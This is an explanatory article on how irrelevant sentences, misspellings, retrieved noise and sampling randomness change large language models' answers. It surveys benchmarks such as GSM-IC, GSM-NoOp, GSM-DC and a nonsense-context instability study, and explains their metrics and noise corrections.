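# How irrelevant and weak inputs change the decisions of large language models, and why repeated runs disagree

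## How a language model turns a prompt into a decision

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text, the prompt, and gives every possible next fragment of text a probability. A program picks one fragment, adds it to the end and runs the network again, and so on until the answer is complete. Ideally that answer would depend on the question and on whatever else in the prompt bears on it. In practice a stray sentence about something else can turn a right answer into a wrong one, misspelled words can do it too, and the same prompt sent twice can bring back two different answers. ("Decision" here means nothing more than which answer comes out.)

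The question "Is 9,677 a prime number?" shows where these disturbances can enter. The number is prime, but *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year, answered no and gave the factorisation as 13 × 745, which equals 9,685.

### From text to scores

The network processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. A common word such as "prime" is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word is split into several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. It also introduced the transformer, the design behind most current models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of transformers,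 though OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the network keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. At every layer, a set of attention heads and then a small feed-forward network compute updates from the stream and add them to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers so far have added. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The paper analyzes toy models of at most two layers, but this addition is part of the architecture and happens in models of any size.

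The feed-forward network handles each position alone. Only attention heads carry anything from one position to another, so an irrelevant sentence at the top of a prompt can reach the answer only through them (leaving aside that it also shifts the position numbers of all the words after it). For the token at position $i$, a head gives each position $j$, up to and including $i$, the weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

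The head computes the query vector $q_i$ from the stream at position $i$ and the key vector $k_j$ from the stream at position $j$. Their product $q_i \cdot k_j is a single number that is larger when the two match better. Each vector has $d_k$ entries (64 in the original transformer), and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the products from growing with the number of entries. The exponential function, $\exp$, makes every term positive, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions $m$ from the first to $i$. Exponentiating and then dividing by the total is called the softmax.

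The result, $a_{ij}$, is the attention weight, a share between 0 and 1, and the weights that a head hands out from one position always add up to 1. If "prime" has a score of 2 and two other tokens have scores of 0, "prime" gets 0.79 and the others split the remaining 0.21. Every further token takes some share from the rest, an effect called attention dilution that grows with the length of the prompt. The head then writes

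$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\, W_O$$

into the stream at position $i$. The value $v_j$ is a vector of what the head can copy from position $j$, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that converts the mixture into the format of the stream.

Elhage and colleagues point out that where an attention head takes information from is separate from what information it takes. A token can receive a large weight and contribute almost nothing because its value vector is small. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give much the same warning in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* about methods that rely on attention weights alone. Explaining errors by where the attention went therefore also requires evidence that the attended tokens affected the output.

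The model's answer comes from the last position in the prompt. Each position has access only to itself and earlier ones, so only the last can draw on the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains for a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. In the example, the last position is the question mark, or in a chat product the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. A final matrix turns the vector there into a raw score, called a logit, for every token on the list. Since the stream is a sum, Ferrando and colleagues can write each logit as a sum of contributions from each head, each feed-forward network and the last token's own starting vector. The logit for "Yes" can therefore fall when any of these many contributions changes.

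### From scores to an answer

A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t / T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u / T)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, the sum runs over every token $u$ on the list, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Suppose the logit of "Yes" is 1 higher than that of "No" and every other token has negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73% and "No" 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 62% and 38%.

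Greedy decoding, also called temperature zero, always takes the token with the highest logit, which here is "Yes". Sampling at temperature 1 draws a token according to the probabilities, so about 27 out of 100 runs (complete generations of an answer) would give "No" with the same prompt. Greedy decoding should remove this variation, but some remains because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can shift the logits slightly.

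The input can shift the logits too. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much added context changes the logit of the right answer at the last position. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", which should continue with "Berlin". Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin." in front raises the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, while the false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich." lowers it by 2.6. The irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful." lowers it by 1.1, and the single word "Calculator." lowers it by 0.2. A fall of 1.1 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to a third relative to any token whose logit did not change.

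A fall of that size would flip the answer about 9677, because the lead of 1 would become a deficit of 0.1. If the lead had been 5, it would have shrunk to 3.9, and the probability of "Yes" would have dropped only from 99.3% to 98.0%. So the harm a disturbance does depends a good deal on the size of the original lead.

### One token and everything after it

The token that comes out goes back in as input. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is a product with one factor for each token, where $w_k$ is the token in place $k$ and $w_{<k}$ stands for everything before it, the prompt included:

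$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

Once "No" stands in the text, the network computes every later token from a text that contains "No".

The models of 2023 made this easy to see. Zhang and colleagues put 1,500 yes/no questions about primes, US senators and flight connections to GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with greedy decoding. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's answers and 98.40% of ChatGPT's, and whenever the answer was wrong a justification for it followed. Yet when the researchers put the false claims from these justifications back to the same model in a fresh session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. It looks as if the wrong first token came first and the false factorisation followed from it. (Part of the gap may have a duller cause: whether 13 divides 9677 is simply an easier question than whether 9677 is prime.)

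A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so the yes or no comes at the end. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the error rate on questions about primes to 10% or less. One likely reason is that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation per token, and it cannot test a large number for primality in a single step unless some standard conjectures in complexity theory are false.

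But reasoning text also consists of tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them. A model asked for the British head of state can answer Queen Elizabeth if it first writes that the year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took an answer from GPT-3.5, replaced each token in turn with likely alternatives, and had the model complete the text many times from each. Some swaps changed the final answer, including some at punctuation marks and spaces, where the effect is harder to explain. On one trivia question, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, was the most common resampled answer up to the 34th token, after which the answers shifted abruptly to a wrong one, Mia Sara.

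Forks also matter under greedy decoding, because a small shift in the logits can change which token ranks first. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows this on three school arithmetic problems with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In one problem, the model put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When the researchers reduced the model's general bias towards frequent tokens, it chose "invited" instead of the comma and got the right answer. These three problems are illustrations and don't measure how often this happens.

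Reasoning models may fail to correct an early mistake in later steps. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two small reasoning models a correct first step on competition mathematics problems, then repeated the test with only the step's resulting figure changed, by 1 or by 10. With the altered step, final accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy also dropped by about 40% when the first step was the model's own mistake rather than a planted one.

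Some wrong answers settle later in the reasoning, though. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tracks which option Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, ranked first at five points in its reasoning on multiple-choice questions. In 33.8% of the wrong answers, the wrong option ranked first by the halfway point and stayed there. In the rest, it took its final lead after that point.

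### Irrelevant, corrupted and weak input

The prime question can illustrate three kinds of input that might disturb this process. Irrelevant context is text that carries no evidence about the correct answer, as in "Computers are useful. Is 9677 a prime number?" Corrupted input is the question with damaged spelling, as in "Is 9677 a prmie nubmer?" A reader can recover the meaning, but the network receives different tokens. Weak input is relevant to the question but gives little evidence for one option over another, as in "A classmate who was mostly guessing thinks 9677 is prime."

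Neither the misspelling nor the remark about computers carries any evidence, so neither should change the answer. Most of the experiments on the subject test this expectation. The classmate's guess is weak evidence, so it may properly move the probabilities a little, but a large move would be a mistake.

A language model learns to continue text, and a sentence about computers is some evidence about what sort of text this is. That is probably part of why the probabilities move at all, but it doesn't justify the answer, because 9677 is prime in every sort of text. Under the same expectation, irrelevant text shouldn't improve an answer either. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, "The capital of France is Paris." raises the logit of "Berlin" by 1.8, apparently by demonstrating the pattern, though it contains no information about Germany.

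### A changed input and a repeated run

If someone asks the prime question once, then asks it again with the sentence about computers added, a different answer is poor evidence that the sentence had any effect. With a 73% chance of "Yes" and a 27% chance of "No", two runs on exactly the same prompt disagree about 39% of the time. Comparing answers to the original and changed prompts therefore means little without also measuring how often runs on the unchanged prompt disagree.

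Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish robustness, which concerns changed conditions, from consistency, which concerns repeated runs under the same conditions. They ran 15 models on two sets of agent tasks, five times per task. For a task with success rate $p$, they score consistency as $(2p - 1)^2$, so five successes or five failures both give 1, while four successes out of five give only 0.36. They set the temperature to zero to prevent variation from sampling, but reasoning models offer no temperature setting and ran on their providers' defaults, so sampling may still affect those models' scores. To measure robustness, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail, then divided accuracy under each change by accuracy without it. This ratio can miss changes in individual answers, because it stays at 1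 if as many answers turn right as turn wrong.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it (ten different strings of nonsense words, two runs each), all at temperature 1. They used only the 20 plain runs to estimate how much apparent change sampling would produce if the nonsense had no effect, then subtracted this noise floor from the change they measured. This gives a fairer estimate of the added text's effect.

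Kukreja and colleagues note that user prompts now come with retrieved passages, tool outputs and snippets of conversation. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang give the example of a coding agent that may read long source files and execution logs before making a small edit, while a research agent works from noisy web results. Much of this text is irrelevant to the current step. An agent also acts on its answers, so a changed answer at one step can have effects that nobody can undo, or cause errors in later steps, as when the answer "No" led to a false factorisation of 9677.

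## How much accuracy is lost when irrelevant text is added

Jia and Liang showed in 2017, before large language models existed, that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering networks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on large language models in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. They used GSM-IC, a set of school arithmetic problems that each contain one irrelevant sentence.

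### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

Shi and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, and inserted an irrelevant sentence just before the question in each. The sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone from the problem, and in the size of their numbers, which gave 58,052 altered problems. They checked by hand that the added sentences left the answers unchanged, then tested two OpenAI models on a sample of 4,000 altered problems.

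In one problem, Maria buys bars of soap that cost $8 and last two months each, and the model must work out how much she will spend on soap in a year. She needs six bars, so the answer is $48, which the model got right. The altered version adds that Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model then multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96. With a second prompt, which had it split the problem into smaller questions first, it treated the 10 months as Maria's own schedule and answered $960. With a third, which had it write a short program, it answered $192. Only the $960 answer used the neighbor's 10 months, so an irrelevant sentence can cause an error even when its number isn't used in the calculation.

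With chain-of-thought prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the versions with irrelevant text added. Accuracy fell less when the model split the problem into parts first (94% to 77.5%) and more when it wrote programs (83% to 54.4%). These drops probably overstate the effect slightly, because the researchers had picked problems that at least one of their prompts could solve. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and the model would fail a few of those problems after almost any change to the wording.

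Shi and colleagues also found that, with chain of thought, the model solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. This is a strict measure, since the sample has about 40 versions of each problem. But if failures were random, a model that is right 72.4% of the time would almost never solve all 40, so it must be much less likely to fail on some problems than on others.

Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%. Drawing 20 solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%, and for 99.7% of the problems at least one of the 20 was right. The irrelevant sentence seems to have usually made the right answer less likely but not impossible.

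### Clauses that look as if they matter

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. For a version called GSM-NoOp, they added clauses that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

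| Model | Accuracy without the clause (%) | Accuracy with the clause (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is for Phi-3-mini, and the baseline seems to be that model's 83.7% accuracy on the original GSM8K problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The models tended to turn any statement with a number into an operation, for example by multiplying whenever a discount came up. Putting eight solved variants of the same question in the prompt, all without the clause, did not repair the drop for the main models, though a few weaker ones improved a lot. Eight solved examples with irrelevant clauses of their own didn't help Llama3-8B either.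 (This differs from GSM-IC, where one such example raised code-davinci-002 from 72.4% to 76.8%.)

However, some of the added clauses could reasonably be read as relevant, though the one in the kiwi problem could not. One question asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins, and adds that the buyers plan to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The official answer of $60 ignores the donation, while o1-preview and o1-mini subtracted the donated items and answered $39. A person might do the same, since school problems rarely include details the solver doesn't need. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from reasonable interpretations of the question.

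Support for the broader claim about pattern matching has also weakened. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they changed only the names and numbers in a problem, but *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reports a significant drop of this kind in only 8 of 20 models. Larger numbers in the new versions may account for some of that drop. This criticism doesn't apply to the irrelevant clauses, which lowered even o1-preview's accuracy by 15 points, when its scores typically varied by about 4 points from one set of problems to another.

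Later models seem to cope better with simple distractions. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added graded amounts of distracting context to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and only the accuracy of gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. But this test is closer to GSM-IC than to the kiwi problem, so it doesn't show how the newest models handle a clause that seems to belong in the calculation. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) still treats failures on such clauses as unexplained and looks for the parts of the network responsible.

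### Distractors in controlled numbers

With one added sentence per problem, GSM-IC can't show what happens as distractors pile up. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC for this purpose. A program writes each problem in three steps:

1. It draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. No chain of arrows leads back to its own start, so the program can put the quantities in an order in which each comes after everything it depends on. From this order it takes a solution path of the desired length.
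2. It adds a chosen number of distractor nodes. Arrows can run from the solution path to a distractor but not the other way, so the answer stays the same.
3. It turns the arrows into sentences from templates, shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together, and asks for the last quantity on the path.

In one of the resulting problems, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, and the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The Arts Campus also has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The number of Meat Markets is therefore 4 × 4 = 16, which the benchmark records as 1, the remainder after division by 5. One distractor gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus as the sum of all three relevant quantities, so a solver can calculate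 it correctly even though it isn't needed for the answer.

Because the graph determines which quantities the solution needs, a program can grade the working as well as the answer. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use every necessary quantity and no others. Step accuracy is the share that also get every calculation right.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each condition. On five-step problems, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less than step accuracy, so these figures overstate how many answers became wrong. GPT-4.1's 26% with one distractor is already very low for five steps of small-number arithmetic, so the unusual format and strict grading probably account for part of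 the difficulty.

The paper also fits a formula to the error rate $E$ for $m$ distractors and $s$ reasoning steps:

$$E(m; s) \propto m^{\delta(s)}$$

A larger exponent $\delta$ means that the error rate grows faster as distractors are added. For Grok-3-Beta, Yang and colleagues give an exponent of 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. The second exponent can't be right for the accuracies above. Accuracy fell from 43% to 19%, so the error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.42, which gives an exponent of about 0.13. With an exponent of 0.49, the error rate would have grown almost fourfold and passed 100%. The conclusion may still hold, but these exponents are poor evidence for it.

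The training results are clearer, though they all come from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Yang and colleagues trained copies of it on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. The copy trained only on clean problems reached a step accuracy of 82.0% on clean tests and 35.9% on tests with distractors. Training with the most distractors raised accuracy on tests with distractors to 78.0% without lowering accuracy on clean tests, which was 82.3%. But learning to skip irrelevant quantities evidently did little to teach the model longer solutions. On problems of 16 to 22 steps with distractors, the copy trained with the most distractors reached 18.6%, compared with 13.2% for the copy trained on clean problems and about 7% for the copies trained with few or a moderate number of distractors.

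### Passages from a search

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine picks documents and a program adds them to the prompt. The search also brings in irrelevant text. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such text using 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words and questions that people had typed into Google. They called the passage with the answer the gold document. A distracting document ranks high in the search but lacks the answer, like a passage on the color of Joséphine's horse when the question is about the color of Napoleon's horse. A random document is unrelated to the question.

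Cuconasu and colleagues found that distracting documents lowered accuracy, but random documents raised it by up to 35% in some set-ups. They suggested that designers of retrieval-augmented systems might make use of this effect.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, repeated the experiments and got the same pattern, then traced most of it to the set-up. The original prompt limited answers to five tokens and included an instruction to write NO-RES if no document had the answer, and every response was cut off after 15 tokens. With the gold document alone, Llama3 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly, and 73.6% of its outputs were placeholders, such as a blank line with a note to extract at most five tokens. Nearly all of these counted as errors. Adding 12 random documents raised accuracy to 68.7%, mostly by reducing this formatting failure.

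Mazuryk and colleagues then put the prompt into each model's chat format, removed the length requirement and the NO-RES option, and allowed answers of up to 100 tokens. Llama3 scored 87.0% with the gold document alone and 85.1% with 14 random documents added. Four other models lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points, though such averages can hide changes in individual answers. Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from random documents when the prompt was worded differently, so they may still help slightly in some cases.

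These later tests always put the gold document right before the question. Mazuryk and colleagues did not use the better prompts to rerun the more realistic case, in which the search may miss the answer. In the original set-up, adding 15 random documents to four search results had raised Llama2's accuracy from 18.7% to 26.1%. The same formatting trouble could explain this gain, but that is a guess.

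*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) reports that random passages reduced performance dramatically, which seems to contradict the finding by Cuconasu and colleagues that noise can help. But Cuconasu and colleagues added random documents to a prompt that already had the gold document, the one containing the answer, so the model could still copy the answer. In the 2023 experiments, a passage goes in front of each intermediate question with no guarantee that it has the answer. A random passage can therefore mislead the model while leaving it with only its own knowledge to answer from. Even passages from a strong search engine lowered performance on StrategyQA and Fermi, two sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning or a rough estimate. The paper proposes using a small separate model to filter out irrelevant passages and training the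 main model to recognize when to use the search results.

Better search doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a good search engine returns fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return look more like the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (2025), which develops ways to measure how distracting a passage is, confirms an earlier finding that irrelevant passages from strong search engines mislead models more than those from weak ones.

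### Which distractors do the most harm

In these experiments, the best predictor of how much accuracy is lost is how closely the added text resembles the task. In GSM-IC, code-davinci-002 with chain of thought solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Accuracy was about 8 points lower when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and about 4 points lower when it used a number similar in size to those in the problem. For text-davinci-003, the second OpenAI model, topic still made a difference of almost 10 points, but mentioning a connected person made almost none.

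The retrieval experiments agree, and they also varied the position of the gold document. Llama2 answered 56.5% of the questions with the gold document alone. With 18 other documents in the prompt, Mazuryk and colleagues found the following accuracies:

| Position of the gold document | With random documents (%) | With distracting documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the question | 56.2 | 37.9 |
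| Farthest from the question | 34.7 | 23.6 |
| In the middle | 29.9 | 18.0 |

So random documents can also lower accuracy a lot when they separate the gold document from the question. These figures come from the original prompt with its 15-token limit, though, and the gaps might shrink with a better prompt. The ranking of positions also varies by model. MPT, the other model in the reproduction, also did worst with the gold document in the middle of eight random ones, but it did slightly better with it at the far end (27.6%) than next to the question (26.1%). Neither GSM-IC nor GSM-DC can show whether position matters in arithmetic, because GSM-IC always puts the extra sentence just before the question and GSM-DC shuffles everything.

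Accuracy also depends on the number of distractors, though each one added doesn't do equal harm. With the gold document next to the question, the first distracting document lowered Llama2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, and 17 more lowered it by only another 5 points. With the gold document in the middle, accuracy kept falling as documents were added on either side, from 33.4% with two to 18.0% with eighteen. Adding distractors also lengthened the prompt, both here and in GSM-DC, so neither experiment separates the effect of their number from the effect of length.

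## Single answers that change while average accuracy holds

After Mazuryk and colleagues repaired the prompt, random documents lowered the models' accuracy by at most 2.6 points. But average accuracy can stay about the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang designed their nonsense-word experiment to detect such changes.

### Ten contexts of made-up words

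A program generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "grfogdm" and "pufozu", leaving out any that are common in English text. The researchers joined these into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) each and put each context before the question as a separate user message.

The questions came from four benchmarks, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Eight models answered every question 20 times with the nonsense and 20 times without it. Reasoning was off, or at its lowest setting for models where it can't be turned off.

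For question $i$, let $s_{i0}$ be the model's chance of a right answer without added text and $s_{ij}$ its chance with context $j$. With $M$ contexts, the change on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The average of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. Instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

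Worst-tail Degradation is the average loss among the tenth of the questions that lost most. If $m$ is a tenth of $N$, rounded up, and $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the most negative change, $\Delta_{(2)}$ the next and so on, then

$$\text{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}$$

An invented benchmark of four questions shows how these can come apart:

| Question | Right without context | Right with context | Change |
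|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −0.4 |
| B | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +0.3 |
| C | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| D | 2 of 20 | 4 of 20 | +0.1 |

Accuracy is 60% in both conditions, so the average change is zero. Instability is (0.4 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.2, or 20 points. A tenth of four questions rounds up to one, so Worst-tail Degradation is the 40-point loss on question A.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that Instability is the average gain plus the average loss, while the change in accuracy is the gain minus the loss. Here both the gain and the loss are 0.1, so Instability is 0.2 and the change in accuracy is 0. He also notes that these measures detect only change, so a question that a model gets wrong in all 40 runs counts as perfectly stable.

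Changes can also cancel within a question, because $\Delta_i$ averages over the ten contexts before the absolute value is taken. If five contexts helped and the other five hurt by the same amount, the question would count as unchanged.

### Why absolute values need a correction

Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the nonsense. Twenty runs without the nonsense might still give 11 right answers and twenty runs with it 8, an apparent loss of 15 points. Other questions would show apparent gains by chance, so these errors roughly cancel in the average change. Instability uses the absolute value of each change, so the errors can't cancel there. For a question like this, the expected size of the apparent change is about 12.5 points even though the true change is zero. Worst-tail Degradation has a similar problem, because the questions with the biggest losses are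 partly those with the worst luck.

To estimate this noise floor, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang simulated a baseline and ten contexts by drawing at random from each question's 20 plain runs, with repeats allowed, so any difference between the baseline and the contexts could only come from sampling. They ran this simulation 1,000 times and subtracted the average Instability or Worst-tail Degradation as the floor.

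About half of the apparent effect for OpenAI's gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro came from sampling. The noise floor made up 2.2 of the 4.6 points of raw Instability and 10.6 of the 20.6 points of raw Worst-tail Degradation.

Subtracting the full floor is also imperfect. It removes too much when the nonsense greatly changes the model's success rate on a question, because random errors in the two directions then mostly cancel. It can remove too little because a question the model answered correctly in all 20 plain runs adds nothing to the floor, even though the model's true success rate on it may be only 97%.

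As a check on Worst-tail Degradation, the researchers picked the worst tenth of the questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on those questions using the other half. Bad luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so this removes selection bias. The loss measured this way was higher than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, so the published losses are, if anything, probably a little too low.

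### Gains and losses that nearly cancel

On MMLU-Pro, after the correction, the results were as follows:

| Model | Accuracy without context (%) | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Worst-tail Degradation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
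| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The clearest case is gpt-4.1. Its average accuracy did not change, but its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. The most stable model without reasoning was gpt-5.5. Its average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, its Instability stayed below 5, and its Worst-tail Degradation reached 12.2.

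The study's highest Instability, 13.6 points for gemini-3.1-flash-lite on GPQA, is a poorer illustration of hidden change because average accuracy visibly rose, by 8.5 points. Reynolds calculates that the raw figures split into an average gain of about 12.5 points and an average loss of about 4. The highest Worst-tail Degradation, 53.2 points for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, is a better illustration because that model's average fell by only 3 points. But the worst tenth of GPQA is just 19 questions, so this figure is uncertain by ten points or more in either direction.

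A model can have low Instability because it had few correct answers to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, gpt-4.1 had an Instability of 1.0, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly to begin with.

Reynolds reused the data from all 32 combinations and found a median absolute change in accuracy of 0.68 points and a median Instability of 6.78. The Instability figure appears to include the noise floor. With the floor subtracted, the median of the published values is about 4 points, still several times the change in accuracy. He also warns against treating the 32 results as independent, since the models answered the same questions and some of the models are closely related.

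Results on most MMLU-Pro questions hardly changed. The 10% of questions that gained most and the 10% that lost most accounted for 88.3% of the total change. Some of this concentration will be due to chance, because sorting questions by observed change puts those with the largest random swings at the two ends.

To classify the errors, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang took the questions on which gpt-5.4's accuracy had changed by more than 20 points, paired right and wrong answers from the two conditions, and had gpt-5.5 label the error in each pair. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors that appeared with the nonsense were calculation slips. Among the errors that disappeared, 36.8% were calculation slips, and in 21.1% the model had answered a different question from the one in the prompt. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors were wrong facts.

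One of their examples is the sum 22 / 2 + 9. Without the nonsense, gpt-5.4 opened with the wrong option, 19, then worked out in its explanation that the total was 20 and corrected itself. With the nonsense, it opened with 19 again, wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and didn't correct itself. So the model nearly gave the wrong answer even on the clean prompt. In another example, the nonsense helped. When asked which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, gpt-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, on the clean prompt and correctly chose E with the nonsense in front.

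### Which questions change

The affected questions differ from model to model, so a developer cannot identify the fragile ones once and watch them in every model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang correlated the per-question changes for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same questions gained and lost in both models, and 0 would mean no relation. The average was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA. Of the MMLU-Pro questions in either of two models' worst tenths, 9% were in both, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

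Noise can push a correlation towards zero, so they checked whether a model's own changes repeat. On MMLU-Pro, the changes measured in one half of the runs correlated with those in the other half at 0.73 on average. At that level of reliability, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still have shown up as at least 0.22. The affected questions are therefore a fairly stable property of each model, at least for these ten contexts, but models don't share them. (On Humanity's Last Exam the changes repeated less well, so the case is weaker there.)

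Ambiguous wording doesn't explain the changes. Three models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the number of flags was unrelated to the size or direction of gpt-5.4's changes.

The model's own uncertainty is a better predictor of how much an answer changes. The researchers measured it as $s_{i0}(1 - s_{i0})$, which is largest when the model gets a question right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong. They estimated uncertainty from one set of plain runs and the change from other runs, so that the same random variation couldn't inflate both. The rank correlation between uncertainty and the squared change was 0.21, which is modest, but noise in the two estimates would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. The correlation with the direction of the change was close to zero. Added text is therefore more likely to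 change gpt-5.4's answer to a question it answers inconsistently, but the inconsistency doesn't indicate whether the answer will get better or worse.

Some of this is expected, since a small lead is easier to overturn than a large one. But the correlation was still 0.21 on a log-odds scale, where equal shifts count equally, and it was between −0.02 and 0.04 when the researchers simulated an identical shift for every question. So the shifts themselves also seem to be larger on uncertain questions.

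### Shorter and more natural contexts

Made-up words carry no evidence and share almost nothing with the questions, so a tendency to copy words from the context can't be the whole explanation. But nobody opens a conversation with 21,000 characters of nonsense, and a model might react differently to such strange text than to ordinary clutter.

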